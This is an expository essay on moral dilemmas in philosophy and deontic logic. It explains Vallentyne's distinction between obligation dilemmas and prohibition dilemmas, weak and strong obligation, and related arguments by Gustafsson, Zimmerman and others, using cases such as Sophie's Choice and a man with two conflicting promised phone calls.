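# Two types of moral dilemma: Vallentyne's distinction between obligation dilemmas and prohibition dilemmas, and how both differ from conflicts of value

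## What counts as a genuine moral dilemma

Philosophers mostly use "moral dilemma" to mean a situation in which a person does wrong whatever he or she does. This is narrower than the everyday sense, which covers any hard choice with something moral at stake. If a right act is available, the choice is not a dilemma in the philosophers' sense, even if that act is hard to find or painful to carry out. Philosophers disagree about whether such dilemmas ever occur. The question also matters in logic, because several standard principles about the word "ought" cannot all be true if dilemmas exist.

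According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, the crucial features of a moral dilemma are that morality requires a person to do each of two actions, that the person can do either one, and that the person cannot do both. The dilemma is genuine only if neither requirement overrides the other, since a stronger requirement would settle what to do.

Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, points out that how much moral dilemmas matter depends on what "wrong" means. If calling an act wrong implies little, nobody need mind if people sometimes cannot avoid acting wrongly. Sayre-McCord uses the word in a stronger sense, in which a person who does wrong is a proper target of blame, or has good reason to feel guilty, for that very act. Most of the dispute is interesting only if "wrong" has this stronger sense.

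### Options, permission and obligation

Suikkanen, in *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas*, defines a person's options as all the mutually exclusive actions available to that person in the situation. Phoning one's wife and making a phone call therefore don't count as two options, because anyone who does the first also does the second. An example of two options is phoning one's wife at exactly five and phoning a friend at exactly five, since a person with one telephone, at least, can't do both.

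An ethical theory sorts these options into the required, the merely permissible and the forbidden. A merely permissible option is one that a person may either take or leave. In deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies inferences about obligation, permission and prohibition, O(A) means that A is obligatory, P(A) that A is permissible, and F(A) that A is forbidden, or wrong. F(A) is the denial of P(A). In most systems, A is permissible exactly when there is no obligation to refrain from A, or in symbols, P(A) if and only if not O(not-A). Someone who believes in moral dilemmas may want to question what this equivalence assumes about obligation.

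### Four cases

The oldest example comes from Plato's *Republic*. Cephalus has suggested that justice is telling the truth and paying back what one has received. Socrates asks about a man who takes weapons from a sane friend, who then goes mad and demands them back. Cephalus agrees that the man ought not to return them. Polemarchus, who takes over the argument, also agrees that the deposit is still in a sense due to its owner. The debt therefore remains, but a stronger consideration outweighs it, and the borrower can still return the weapons later if the friend recovers.

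Sartre (1946) described a pupil in wartime France whose elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The young man wanted to avenge his brother by going to England to join the Free French. But his mother, estranged from a husband who leaned towards collaboration, lived alone with him, and he was her one consolation. Anything he did for her was sure to help, while his attempt to fight might come to nothing, since he might wait indefinitely in a camp in Spain or end up filling in forms in an office. Sartre saw the pupil as hesitating between two kinds of morality, one of personal devotion and one of wider scope but more debatable validity.

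The third case is from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live and which will die. She can save one child, save the other, or refuse to choose, in which case both will die.

Suikkanen supplies a case with much less blood in it. David has promised to call his wife at exactly 5pm and, through forgetfulness, has promised a friend a call at exactly 5pm as well. He can call his wife, call his friend, or call neither. (The muddle is David's own doing, and some philosophers put conflicts that people bring on themselves in a separate class.)

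Sophie and David each have an option that fails both demands, and it seems the worst one available. It does not follow that one of the remaining options is permissible. Someone who thinks that Sophie faces a dilemma can agree that she has a compelling moral reason to choose a child rather than refuse, and still hold that she does wrong in choosing. One of the deepest disagreements in the subject is whether an option that is better than the alternatives must be permissible.

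Sophie's case also differs from the student's in its source. The student's two duties are different, so one might hope to settle the conflict by ranking them. A general ranking of duties is not very plausible, though. Preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but the harm may be slight and the promise important. Even if there were a ranking, it would not help Sophie, because her conflict comes from a single principle, that a parent should save her child, which applies to each of her two children. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it makes no sense for a principle to override itself.

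All four conflicts arise from how things happen to be. Bernard Williams insisted on this feature, and Beirlaen (2011) defends him in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*. Williams set aside people whose principles no conceivable world could satisfy, such as a man who thinks he ought to avoid all blood sports and also ought to go foxhunting. David's principles can be satisfied together, since he could have kept both promises if his friend had asked for a call at six.

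Williams also distinguished two forms of conflict. In one, a person ought to do A and ought to do B but cannot do both: O(A) and O(B), with A and B incompatible. In the other, a person ought to do something and also ought not to do it: O(C) and O(not-C). Agamemnon, in Greek legend, seems to be an example of the second form. As commander he ought to sacrifice his daughter so that the fleet can sail for Troy, and as her father he ought not to. Williams thought that this description obscures the source of the conflict, and that it is more accurate to say that Agamemnon has two separate duties, to further the expedition and to refrain from the killing, which circumstances prevent him from fulfilling together. The choice of description matters because saying that someone ought and ought not to do the same thing sounds like a contradiction, unlike saying that he ought to do each of two incompatible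 things.

### Prima facie and all-things-considered obligation

The debate over moral dilemmas depends on distinguishing prima facie duties from what one ought to do all things considered, a distinction that ordinary talk of duties blurs. W. D. Ross, the British moral philosopher, used "prima facie duty" for a moral consideration that favours an act but that stronger considerations can defeat. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, gives what he regards as a paradigm case of conflict between such duties. You have promised to meet a friend for lunch, and on the way you come upon the victim of an accident. You have a prima facie obligation to keep the promise and another to help the victim. The obligation to help overrides the other, so you ought, all things considered, to stay with the victim.

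Zimmerman (1995), in *Prima Facie Obligation and Doing the Best One Can*, offers a way to define prima facie obligation precisely. He compares two courses of events that are as alike as possible, except that you keep the promise in one and break it in the other. If keeping the promise makes for the better course, you have a prima facie obligation to keep it. That is what people mean when they add "all else being equal". In the actual choice all else is not equal, because keeping the lunch date also means leaving an injured person by the road. Your all-things-considered obligation depends on comparing the courses of events actually open to you, with all their differences included. Zimmerman bases this account on the view that people ought always to do the best they can, which he acknowledges is controversial. The distinction between prima facie and all-things-considered obligations does not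 depend on that view.

Because there are two kinds of obligation, obligations can conflict in three ways, which Zimmerman (1996) lists in *Dilemmas*. Zimmerman uses "overall" to mean "all-things-considered", and counts obligations as conflicting when a person can satisfy each of them but not all of them together.

Prima facie obligations often conflict with one another, as in the roadside case. An overall obligation can also conflict with a prima facie one, which happens when one obligation outweighs another. Plato's borrower has an overall obligation to keep the weapons, but he still has a prima facie obligation to return them to their owner. The third kind of conflict is between two overall obligations, where the person ought to do A and ought to do B even after every consideration has been weighed.

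Only this last pairing is in dispute. Vallentyne (1992), in *Moral Dilemmas and Comparative Conceptions of Morality*, assumes that prima facie obligations can conflict and asks only about obligations that hold all things considered. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, makes the same distinction.

Brink accepts that insoluble conflicts are possible, but he denies that a person has two overall obligations when two prima facie obligations are exactly balanced and neither overrides the other. He holds that the only overall obligation in such a conflict is to satisfy one or the other. On this view, if David's two promises weigh the same, he ought to call his wife or his friend, and he does nothing wrong by calling either. A tie is therefore not enough to establish a dilemma. Believers in dilemmas also need a reason to think that a tie leaves both obligations in full force instead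 of leaving the person free to choose.

### Four things that are not genuine dilemmas

Sayre-McCord separates genuine dilemmas from several situations that resemble them, and the borders are worth going over with the cases in hand.

Not knowing which act is right does not by itself put a person in a moral dilemma. Whatever the person does may be wrong, but it does not follow that whatever they do will be wrong. Sartre's student is a shaky example of a dilemma because much of Sartre's description concerns uncertain results. If the student knew that he would make a real difference to the defeat of Germany, perhaps he ought to go; if he knew that he would spend the war filling in forms, perhaps he ought to stay. On this reading, he lacks information and may face no dilemma. Other philosophers reply that the two obligations are equally weighty and that uncertainty is irrelevant. Sartre himself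 concluded that no rule of general morality could tell the student what to do, and that he had to choose for himself.

McConnell compares the situation to history or physics, where some evidence may support one hypothesis and some a rival. An investigator who cannot tell which is correct has no reason yet to doubt that one of them is. So when a believer in dilemmas presents a hard case and asks, "Then what should he do?", an opponent can admit to not knowing. This is a fair defence, but it does not show that the hard case has an answer.

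A conflict in which one duty outweighs the other is not a genuine dilemma either, even when the outweighed duty still has some moral effect. Someone who breaks a promise for good reason may owe an explanation, an apology or some compensation. Sayre-McCord's explanation is that the person has disappointed a legitimate expectation, which one can do while acting rightly. Guilt is more contentious, and some philosophers have used it to argue that genuine dilemmas exist.

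Other choices are among people who have no particular claim on one's help. A donor who can afford a meaningful gift to only one charity has to pass over other good ones, and hardly anybody thinks that this is wrong. Giving nothing might be wrong, but failing to give to a particular charity is not, so long as it had no special claim to the money. Sophie and David are in a different position, because each of Sophie's children has a claim on her as their mother, and David has promised to call each of the two people waiting. That difference does not prove that they face dilemmas, but it means that their cases cannot be dismissed as easily as the donor's.

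Finally, a choice can be agonising and still have a right answer. In Sophocles' play, Antigone's brother has died fighting against Thebes, and Creon, the king and her uncle, has forbidden anyone to bury him. Some readers think she deserves condemnation whatever she does. Antigone defends the burial as right, and Sayre-McCord observes that Creon's son Haemon and the prophet Tiresias side with her. If they are right, her situation is terrible but not a dilemma. Zimmerman, who denies that there are genuine dilemmas, grants that people can face excruciating choices. A dilemma may also cause little distress. David will probably not be very troubled, yet if breaking a promise is always wrong, his options are as bad in kind as any in Greek tragedy.

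All these cases concern what one person ought to do. *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts* (McConnell 1988) examines clashes between the obligations of two people. These are a separate problem because each person alone may be able to do what he or she ought to do.

### The traditional denial and the modern debate

For most of the history of ethics, the leading moral theorists held that genuine dilemmas cannot occur. Kant called a conflict of duties inconceivable because a duty expresses the practical necessity of an action, and two opposed rules cannot both be necessary. If it is a duty to follow one, following the other is contrary to duty. Mill argued that there can be only one ultimate standard of conduct, because with several, one might approve what another condemned, and people would need a further principle to decide between them. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, made it a basic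 postulate of ethics that when two methods of reasoning about conduct conflict, one of them needs changing or discarding. Ross had the most room for conflict, since he recognised many independent moral principles and no fixed ranking among them. But he thought conflicts arise only between prima facie duties, which he did not regard as duties strictly speaking, and never between duties proper.

These are assertions of principle more than arguments, and Sidgwick openly presents his as a postulate. McConnell, who himself rejects dilemmas, complained in 1978 that philosophers who called them incoherent had rarely explained why. Ross, for example, wrote that requiring and forbidding the same act would put an end to all ethical judgment, but he did not explain how.

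The challenge came from E. J. Lemmon's "Moral Dilemmas" (1962) and Williams's *Ethical Consistency* (1965). Williams compared moral conflict with conflicts of belief and desire, and he thought that philosophers had made the subject unrealistic by neglecting the place of emotion in morality. Both men accepted that dilemmas are possible and concluded that some accepted principle about "ought" must be rejected. Their opponents kept the principles and denied that dilemmas are possible. Vallentyne (1989) remarked in *Two types of moral dilemmas* that almost everyone on either side had been arguing about obligation dilemmas, in which more than one action is obligatory, and had overlooked prohibition dilemmas, in which no available action is permissible.

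## Vallentyne's two types: obligation dilemmas and prohibition dilemmas

Vallentyne calls a choice a deontic dilemma when a person will violate the relevant standard whatever he or she does. The standard may be morality, the law, etiquette or the rules of a club. Vallentyne distinguishes two types. In an obligation dilemma, the person is obliged to do each of two actions and can do either one, but not both. In a prohibition dilemma, every action open to the person is forbidden.

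Suikkanen uses David's two promised calls to show the difference. An ethical theory allows obligation dilemmas if it requires David to call his wife and also requires him to call his friend. A theory allows prohibition dilemmas if it forbids all three options: calling his wife, calling his friend, and calling neither.

Both definitions refer to obligation and permission, not to values. Someone torn between loyalty and fairness is in neither kind of dilemma if acting on one of them is permissible. David's dilemma arises from promise-keeping alone, so a prohibition dilemma does not require a conflict between values.

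According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a moral theory can fail to guide action by recommending incompatible actions, or by having what Thomas E. Hill calls gaps, where it offers no way, even in principle, of working out what to do. The encyclopedia counts dilemmas as incompatible recommendations, but prohibition dilemmas fit neither description very well. A theory that produces one gives a verdict on every option, so it has no gap, but every verdict is "wrong", so it recommends none of them.

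Whether an obligation dilemma is also a prohibition dilemma depends on what "obligatory" means. If David must call his wife and must call his friend, but can call only one of them, he does wrong whichever he calls, so his obligation dilemma seems to be a prohibition dilemma as well.

### Weak and strong obligation

People often call an action obligatory when it would be wrong not to do it. This leaves open whether the action itself is permissible. Vallentyne therefore distinguishes two senses of the word, both about what is obligatory all things considered. An action is *weakly obligatory* if no alternative is permissible. It is *strongly obligatory* if it is permissible and no alternative is.

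Every strongly obligatory action is also weakly obligatory, because the strong definition adds a condition to the weak one. In ordinary cases the extra condition makes no difference. When you come across the accident victim on your way to lunch, staying to help is permissible and leaving is not, so staying is obligatory in both senses.

The two senses coincide whenever at least one option is permissible. Suppose that some option is permissible and that A is weakly obligatory. None of the alternatives to A is permissible, so A itself must be permissible, which makes it strongly obligatory. Most writers assume, usually without saying so, that some option is always permissible, so they don't need to distinguish the two senses.

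An option can be obligatory in one sense but not the other only when none of the person's options is permissible. If exactly one option is permissible, it is obligatory in both senses and the others are obligatory in neither. If two or more are permissible, as when a donor may give to either of two good charities, no option is obligatory in either sense.

### Three results

Vallentyne draws three conclusions from these definitions. They hold for any standard, moral or not, and concern actions that are alternatives, meaning that the person can do at most one of them.

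*Strong-obligation dilemmas are impossible.* Suppose that somebody did face one, so that A and B are incompatible and each is strongly obligatory.

1. Since A is strongly obligatory, no alternative to A is permissible.
2. B is an alternative to A, so B is not permissible.
3. But B is strongly obligatory too, and strongly obligatory actions are permissible, so B is permissible.

Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other, so nobody can face such a dilemma. Vallentyne argues more briefly that at most one action can be both necessary and sufficient to satisfy a standard. If satisfying the standard requires doing A, then doing B instead cannot be enough.

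When no option is permissible, every option is weakly obligatory, because weak obligation requires only that none of an option's alternatives be permissible. No option is strongly obligatory, however, because a strongly obligatory action must itself be permissible.

*With at least two options, weak-obligation dilemmas and prohibition dilemmas occur in exactly the same situations.* As already shown, if no option is permissible, every option is weakly obligatory, and any two of them make a weak-obligation dilemma. Conversely, suppose that A and B are incompatible and both weakly obligatory. Because A is weakly obligatory, every alternative to A is impermissible, including B. Because B is weakly obligatory, A is impermissible too. No option is therefore permissible, so the person faces a prohibition dilemma.

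The proviso about two options excludes the case where someone's only feasible action is wrong. That person would have no permissible option, but also no second action for the first to conflict with. Vallentyne assumes that people always have more than one feasible action, which is reasonable if they are to make a choice at all.

So in the strong sense of "obligatory" there are no obligation dilemmas, and in the weak sense every obligation dilemma is also a prohibition dilemma. This conflicts with how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which credits the distinction to Vallentyne, classifies two standard examples. It says that Sartre's student faces an obligation dilemma, if he faces a genuine dilemma at all, and that Sophie faces a prohibition dilemma. Under the 1992 definitions, the two cases cannot differ in this way. If the student's obligations to go and to stay are both strong,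 his situation cannot arise. If they are both weak, he has no permissible option, so he is in a prohibition dilemma, as Sophie is. Anyone who wants to distinguish the two cases in this way needs another definition of obligation.

The 1992 paper is about particular acts, which philosophers call action tokens, not types of act. David's calling his wife at five o'clock on a certain afternoon is a particular act, whereas calling one's wife is a type of act that people can do at many times and in many ways. Vallentyne says in a note that the issue is a bit different for types and leaves it to his earlier work.

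Suppose David had made only the promise to his wife and could call her from his office or from the street. Both calls would be permissible, so neither would be obligatory in either sense. Yet calling her, as a type of act, would plainly be obligatory. Vallentyne's definitions give the expected answers only if we decide beforehand how finely to divide a person's options, and count David's calling his wife as one option, wherever he calls from.

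### David's three options

If breaking a promise is always wrong, all things considered, and no excuse or competing promise changes that, then all three of David's options are wrong, because each breaks at least one promise.

| Option | Permissible? | Weakly obligatory? | Strongly obligatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call his wife | No: he breaks his promise to his friend | Yes: both alternatives are wrong | No: the call is itself wrong |
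| Call his friend | No: he breaks his promise to his wife | Yes: both alternatives are wrong | No: the call is itself wrong |
| Call neither | No: he breaks both promises | Yes: both alternatives are wrong | No: his silence is itself wrong |

The bottom row is strange because calling neither is weakly obligatory, even though David has promised nobody that he will stay off the telephone and breaks two promises by doing so. No one who thought that David had conflicting obligations would have listed this as one of them. It is weakly obligatory only because his other two options are wrong.

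The answer differs under other moral views. If the promise to his wife outweighs the promise to his friend, calling her is the only permissible option and is obligatory in both senses. If the promises weigh the same and David need only keep one or the other, as Brink holds, both calls are permissible and neither is obligatory. No moral view implies that both calls are strongly obligatory.

### Why Vallentyne prefers the strong sense

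Vallentyne thinks that strong obligation is the more important notion, because only it has significant implications for what to do. If David learns that calling his wife is weakly obligatory, he does not yet know whether this option differs in status from the others, since all his options may be wrong, in which case all are weakly obligatory. If he learns that calling her is strongly obligatory, he knows that it is his only permissible option. Vallentyne would therefore reserve the word "obligatory" for strong obligation and call weakly obligatory actions "quasi-obligatory".

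Vallentyne's point is perhaps a little overstated, because weak obligation can give some guidance. Someone who knows that an action is weakly obligatory knows that every alternative is wrong, so only that action could be permissible. If they also know that some other option is *not* weakly obligatory, they can infer that something is permissible, and it must be the weakly obligatory action. In a dilemma, though, every option is weakly obligatory, so knowing this doesn't help anyone choose, and Vallentyne's point holds for the cases under debate.

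Neither sense distinguishes greater from lesser wrongs. Refusing to choose seems to be Sophie's worst option, yet if all three of her options are wrong, all three have the same status in both senses. To tell Sophie what to do, a believer in dilemmas has to add something. Suikkanen mentions one possible addition when discussing another case, in which a demon will torture your friend for twenty years if you keep an appointment with her. A theorist who thinks that keeping and breaking the appointment are both wrong could add that you have a conditional obligation to break it, because breaking it is less wrong.

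Several philosophers besides Vallentyne build permission into obligation. Suikkanen reports that Ross and, more recently, Douglas Portmore have regarded obligation dilemmas as conceptually impossible, on the ground that a required action must be permissible and its alternatives forbidden, which amounts to strong obligation. De Haan (2001), in *The definition of moral dilemmas*, found the same notion behind several logical arguments against dilemmas that had seemed very different. They all rely on a concept of "ought" on which, if A ought to be done, A is permissible and an incompatible action B is not.

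If De Haan is right, these arguments succeed against obligation dilemmas in the strong sense but not against prohibition dilemmas. De Haan concludes that "ought" is too strong to define moral dilemmas and that "reason" is too weak, since people can have reasons for incompatible actions without being in a dilemma. This is a problem for believers, who need a definition on which dilemmas are at least possible. Vallentyne's notion of a prohibition dilemma seems to offer one, because it uses neither concept and requires only that no option be permissible.

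According to Suikkanen, Sayre-McCord argues that one can derive a contradiction from an obligation dilemma only with further substantial premises that are not truths of logic. Vallentyne's first result needs no such premises because he defines "obligatory" as "permissible, with no permissible alternative", and the contradiction follows from that definition. Someone who believes in dilemmas but does not use the word in that way can accept the proof and deny that it applies to the obligations they have in mind. Vallentyne's claim that obligation dilemmas are impossible is therefore only as interesting as strong obligation is, which is why his remarks about guiding action matter to his case.

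### A club that forbids breaking promises

Nobody has yet found a contradiction in prohibition dilemmas, but that doesn't prove they are coherent. To show that they are, Vallentyne imagines a club whose rules absolutely prohibit breaking a promise. A member who makes conflicting promises may have no option that the rules permit. If David were a member, the table above would correctly describe his position under those rules.

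The club may have been unwise to adopt such a rule, but everyone can tell what it forbids. The rule also passes a test of consistency proposed by the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus, who defended the possibility of moral dilemmas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her test counts a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. The club's rule meets this condition because members could always obey it in a world where none of them ever made conflicting promises.

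Other standards always leave something permissible. In classical utilitarianism, as Suikkanen sets it out, an option is required if its consequences are better than those of every other option, and if several options tie for best, each is merely permissible. When utilitarians and members of the club call an action permissible, they both mean that it does not violate the standard, but their standards differ. The general concept of permission therefore does not guarantee that every choice includes a permissible option.

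The example leaves open whether morality resembles the club. Vallentyne allows that the nature of morality may ensure that some action is always permissible, even though the rules of clubs and etiquette do not. He insists only that this "needs to be established, not assumed". Earl Conee, whom he answers in the 1992 paper, agrees with him about clubs but argues that morality is different.

### The axiom Vallentyne rejects

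Standard deontic logic guarantees a permissible option. One of its principles, which Vallentyne writes as Per(p) v Per(~p), is that for any action, either doing it or not doing it is permissible. If David is in a prohibition dilemma, calling his wife is wrong, so the principle implies that not calling her is permissible. But if he doesn't call her, he must either call his friend or call neither, and both are wrong too. Assuming that an omission is permissible only if there is some permissible way of carrying it out, the principle is incompatible with the dilemma.

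The principle goes back to Georg Henrik von Wright, the Finnish philosopher who founded modern deontic logic. Without it, the same act could be both obligatory and forbidden. According to Sart (2009), von Wright was reluctant to accept this and settled the question by appealing to ordinary language, since people seem unwilling to describe any act that way. Sart considers the resulting restriction too severe.

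Vallentyne's two senses of obligation make the appeal to ordinary language look weaker. Sart notes that one can also state von Wright's principle as "if an act is obligatory, then it is permitted". The two versions are equivalent if "obligatory" has the weak sense, in which an act is obligatory when it is not permissible to omit it. They are not equivalent in the strong sense, in which every obligatory act is permitted by definition. Sart's version then remains true even if prohibition dilemmas occur, because a person who faces one has no strongly obligatory option. Vallentyne can therefore agree with ordinary speakers that no obligatory act is forbidden, and still deny that there is always a permissible option.

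He denies it because of the club example. A principle of logic should hold whatever the rules are, but this one fails for the club's rules, which are coherent. In *Answers to Five Questions on Normative Ethics*, Vallentyne (2007) describes the exclusion of prohibition dilemmas as a substantive normative view, not part of deontic logic. He recommends rejecting the axiom and asking instead whether such dilemmas are possible given the nature of morality.

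A logician can restrict deontic logic to moral obligation, which would make clubs irrelevant, but the axiom would then need some support from the nature of morality, as Vallentyne says. Suppose one person thinks that breaking a promise is always wrong, and another thinks that doing the best one can is never wrong. They disagree about what morality forbids, and therefore about whether David can act permissibly. Adding the axiom to the logic would settle the disagreement in the second person's favor without any argument. Vallentyne therefore says in the 1992 paper that nobody can settle the question in a morally neutral way, because it concerns the content of the correct moral norms.

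Opponents of dilemmas can therefore no longer rely on the axiom and have to defend a claim about morality. Those who believe in dilemmas still have to show that they occur, since a coherent description of a dilemma is no evidence that anyone has ever been in one. Vallentyne does not argue in the 1992 paper that moral prohibition dilemmas occur.

### The claim from 1987 to 2007

As a graduate student at Pittsburgh, Vallentyne became interested in moral dilemmas through Sayre-McCord. His first paper on the subject, "Prohibition Dilemmas and Deontic Logic", appeared in *Logique et Analyse* in 1987, and "Two Types of Moral Dilemmas" followed in *Erkenntnis* in 1989. In 1992 he cited both to support the claim that deontic logic does not guarantee a permissible action in every choice.

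In the abstract of his 1989 paper, Vallentyne argues that the two types are distinct, and that the case against the conceptual possibility of obligation dilemmas is much stronger than the case against prohibition dilemmas. By 1992 he was more definite, calling strong-obligation dilemmas "clearly impossible".

In his 2007 retrospect, a short summary of his contributions to ethics, Vallentyne makes essentially the same claim as in 1992 but words it slightly more loosely. He defines an obligation dilemma as a situation in which each of two "distinct" feasible actions is obligatory, whereas in 1992 the actions had to be incompatible. The earlier wording is better because two distinct actions, such as phoning one's wife and making a phone call, can both be obligatory without conflict.

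Vallentyne added in 2007 that as far as he could tell only a few people had taken up his view, "but it seems exactly right to me". PhilArchive's *Citations of "Two Types of Moral Dilemmas"* supports his impression that few had, since it includes only three works dated before 2007: De Haan's article, one by Matthew Kramer on whether "ought" implies "can", and one by Vallentyne himself on another subject.

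Most of the listed works are later, and they include several attempts to restate moral theories as forms of consequentialism, the family of views on which an act's rightness depends on how good its consequences are. Talbot (2020), in *Why Impossible Options Are Better*, observes that theories that allow dilemmas have proved difficult to restate this way. Suikkanen, who works on the same problem, uses Vallentyne's distinction to separate two things a restatement might have to reproduce: a requirement to take more than one of the options, and the absence of any permissible option.

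## Whether the two types are really different

If Vallentyne's results are right, an obligation dilemma is either impossible or the same situation as a prohibition dilemma. Whether the two types are really different depends on how one defines "obligatory", "permissible" and "forbidden" in terms of each other. Under the usual definitions, there is no difference between the types.

### One axiom for both

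Logicians usually define "obligatory" and "permissible" in terms of each other, a relation called duality. An act is obligatory when omitting it is not permissible, and permissible when omitting it is not obligatory. The pattern comes from necessity and possibility, where something is necessary when its opposite is not possible. Logicians also usually define an act as forbidden when it is not permissible.

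Given duality, the axiom Vallentyne rejects is equivalent to deontic consistency, the principle that an action cannot be both obligatory and forbidden.

1. Either an act or its omission is permissible: P(A) or P(not-A).
2. By duality, P(A) means not O(not-A), and P(not-A) means not O(A). Line 1 therefore becomes: not O(not-A), or not O(A).
3. So O(A) and O(not-A) are not both true.

The steps also work in reverse, so lines 1 and 3 are equivalent. Line 1 excludes prohibition dilemmas, and line 3 excludes dilemmas in which a person ought to do something and ought not to do it. A logician who accepts duality therefore has to exclude both types or neither. If the logician excludes neither, anyone in a dilemma of one type is also in a dilemma of the other, because "forbidden to do and forbidden to omit" means the same as "obligatory to omit and obligatory to do".

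The traditional scheme puts everything a person might do into exactly one of three classes: obligatory, optional or impermissible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), this scheme is equivalent, given the usual definitions, to the principle that obligations never conflict. If David ought to call his wife and also ought not to, calling her is both obligatory and impermissible, so it falls into two classes.

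The equivalence fails if "obligatory" means strongly obligatory. Line 3 is then true by definition, while line 1 may still be false. Vallentyne can therefore accept deontic consistency and reject the axiom, but only because he has given up half of duality. He denies that an act is obligatory whenever it is impermissible to omit it.

### A set that may be empty

In a simple model of these relations, G is the set of a person's permissible options. The usual semantics for deontic logic has a similar set, the possible worlds in which nobody violates any actual obligation, which by stipulation is never empty. Vallentyne's proposal amounts to dropping that stipulation. In the 1992 paper, Vallentyne points out that the set of morally good enough lives open to a person may be empty.

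Both senses of obligation depend only on what is in G:

- An option is weakly obligatory when G contains no other option.
- An option is strongly obligatory when G contains that option and no other.

The model explains the odd result that calling neither is weakly obligatory for David. If G is empty, it contains no option other than calling neither, because it contains nothing. Logicians call such a claim vacuously true, just as it is vacuously true that every coin in an empty purse is both gold and silver.

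To omit an option is to take another one, so the axiom "an act or its omission is permissible" means that G is never empty. If one defines obligation in the strong sense, duality no longer holds by definition, but one can derive it by adding this axiom. A philosopher who uses "obligatory" in the strong sense and also relies on duality has therefore already assumed that there are no prohibition dilemmas.

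The model partly supports Vallentyne's claim that the types are distinct. If obligation is strong, "obligations conflict" and "nothing is permissible" are different claims, and only the first is contradictory. But the model allows only one kind of dilemma, the situation where G is empty.

### Definitions that exclude both types

Gustafsson (2020), in *Permissibility Is the Only Feasible Deontic Primitive*, rejects duality for a reason unconnected with dilemmas. Moral error theory, classically stated by J. L. Mackie in 1977, is the view that all moral claims are false, typically on the ground that there are no moral properties. An error theorist thinks it false that David is obliged to call his wife, and also false that it is permissible for him not to call her. Under duality the two claims cannot both be false, because the first is the denial of the second. Duality therefore makes error theory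 false by definition. Gustafsson thinks a definition should not settle the matter. Error theory may well be mistaken, but its supporters don't seem to have misunderstood the word "obligatory".

One might reply that permissibility is only the absence of a prohibition, not a moral property, so an error theorist can call everything permissible. Gustafsson answers that a view on which everything is permissible seems to differ from a view on which no act has any moral status. He draws an analogy with law: in a state of nature, where there is no legal system, an act is neither legally forbidden nor legally permitted. Likewise, to call an act morally permissible is, roughly, to claim that it conforms with the moral law, which implies that there is a moral law. Denying that an act is permissible does not imply this, so a bare denial is too weak to define a moral status.

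Gustafsson himself defines an act as obligatory when it is permissible and omitting it is not. This is strong obligation, which excludes obligation dilemmas for the reason already given. He treats "forbidden" as "obligatory to omit", so an act is forbidden when it is not permissible and omitting it is permissible.

The second definition excludes prohibition dilemmas. Suppose that calling his wife and not calling her were both forbidden to David. Not calling her would then be permissible, because calling her is forbidden, and also not permissible, because not calling her is forbidden. So Gustafsson starts from the notion of obligation that Vallentyne prefers but rules out the type of dilemma that Vallentyne wanted to keep.

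Gustafsson offers the definitions to people willing to give up the conceptual possibility of dilemmas, not as an argument against dilemmas. He argues that anyone unwilling to give it up must do without any such definition. On a "maximally prescriptive" view, every act and every omission is obligatory, and nothing is permissible. Error theory also implies that nothing is permissible, but it implies that nothing is obligatory either. No definition of obligation in terms of permissibility alone could capture that difference. The same reasoning applies to prohibition, because a view on which every act is forbidden, like error theory, also implies that nothing is permissible.

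Anyone who wants prohibition dilemmas to be possible must therefore treat "forbidden" as a basic concept alongside "permissible". Gustafsson argues that permissibility can't be defined in terms of prohibition either, because error theory and the view that everything is permissible both imply that nothing is forbidden. Vallentyne thus needs two basic concepts where Gustafsson needs one. If ethics should use as few basic concepts as possible, this is a reason to prefer Gustafsson's view, but it seems a weak one, and it wouldn't persuade anybody who already thought that Sophie does wrong whatever she does.

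Gustafsson's definition of "forbidden" is also in some tension with his informal account, on which a forbidden act is one that violates the moral law. That account allows an act and its omission to both violate the law, as David's call and his failure to call both do under the rule of Vallentyne's imaginary club. The definition excludes this only by adding that omitting a forbidden act is permissible, which a believer in dilemmas has no reason to accept.

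### Nothing permissible, or everything forbidden

Gustafsson's discussion of error theory creates a problem for one of Vallentyne's formulations. The abstract of Vallentyne's 1989 paper describes a prohibition dilemma as a situation in which no feasible action is permissible, while his 1992 paper describes it as one in which all feasible actions are wrong. These descriptions are equivalent if "wrong" just means "not permissible". But if error theory is true, no action is permissible and none is wrong either, so nobody is in a dilemma. Gustafsson says in a note that he would not count such situations as moral dilemmas. The 1992 wording is therefore better, because it requires every option to be positively forbidden.

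The empty-set model has the same defect, since G is empty in both cases. Tiefensee and Wheeler, in *Why formal objections to the error theory are sound*, discuss a related semantics on which an act is obligatory if it occurs in every morally good state. An act is then not obligatory only if it fails to occur in some good state. Error theorists deny that there are any good states, so on this semantics they cannot call any obligation claim false. Every act would be obligatory, just as every act is weakly obligatory for David when G is empty.

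The remedy is to add a second set, B, of forbidden options. In most choices, B contains every option not in G. In a prohibition dilemma, G is empty and B contains every option, while under error theory both sets are empty. The definition of weak obligation must also change, so that an option is weakly obligatory when all its alternatives are in B, rather than merely absent from G. Vallentyne's equivalence still holds, because if two incompatible options are both weakly obligatory, each is forbidden as an alternative to the other, and so is every other option.

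The axiom that a believer in dilemmas has to reject does change. It is the principle that an act and its omission are never both forbidden. Denying that at least one of the two is always permissible is not enough to allow for dilemmas, because an error theorist denies that too.

A critic could object that all this takes error theory too seriously. Tiefensee and Wheeler argue that formal difficulties like these are good reasons to reject it. Any account of moral language has to explain how "obligatory" and "permissible" differ in meaning, usually by specifying when one is true and the other false. Error theorists can't explain the difference that way. The fact that their view seems conceivable doesn't show that it is consistent. Frege believed a principle about sets was consistent until Russell derived a contradiction from it.

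The paper was a reply to Streumer and Wodak's *Why formal objections to the error theory fail* (2021). Streumer and Wodak hold that "every action is either permissible or impermissible" is a substantive claim about morality and not a truth of logic. They imagine people who believe that every house is either spiritually pure or impure. Someone who thinks there is no such thing as spiritual purity will deny that a house is either, without making a logical error. They also point out that "immortal" does not mean "not mortal", since otherwise every stone would be immortal.

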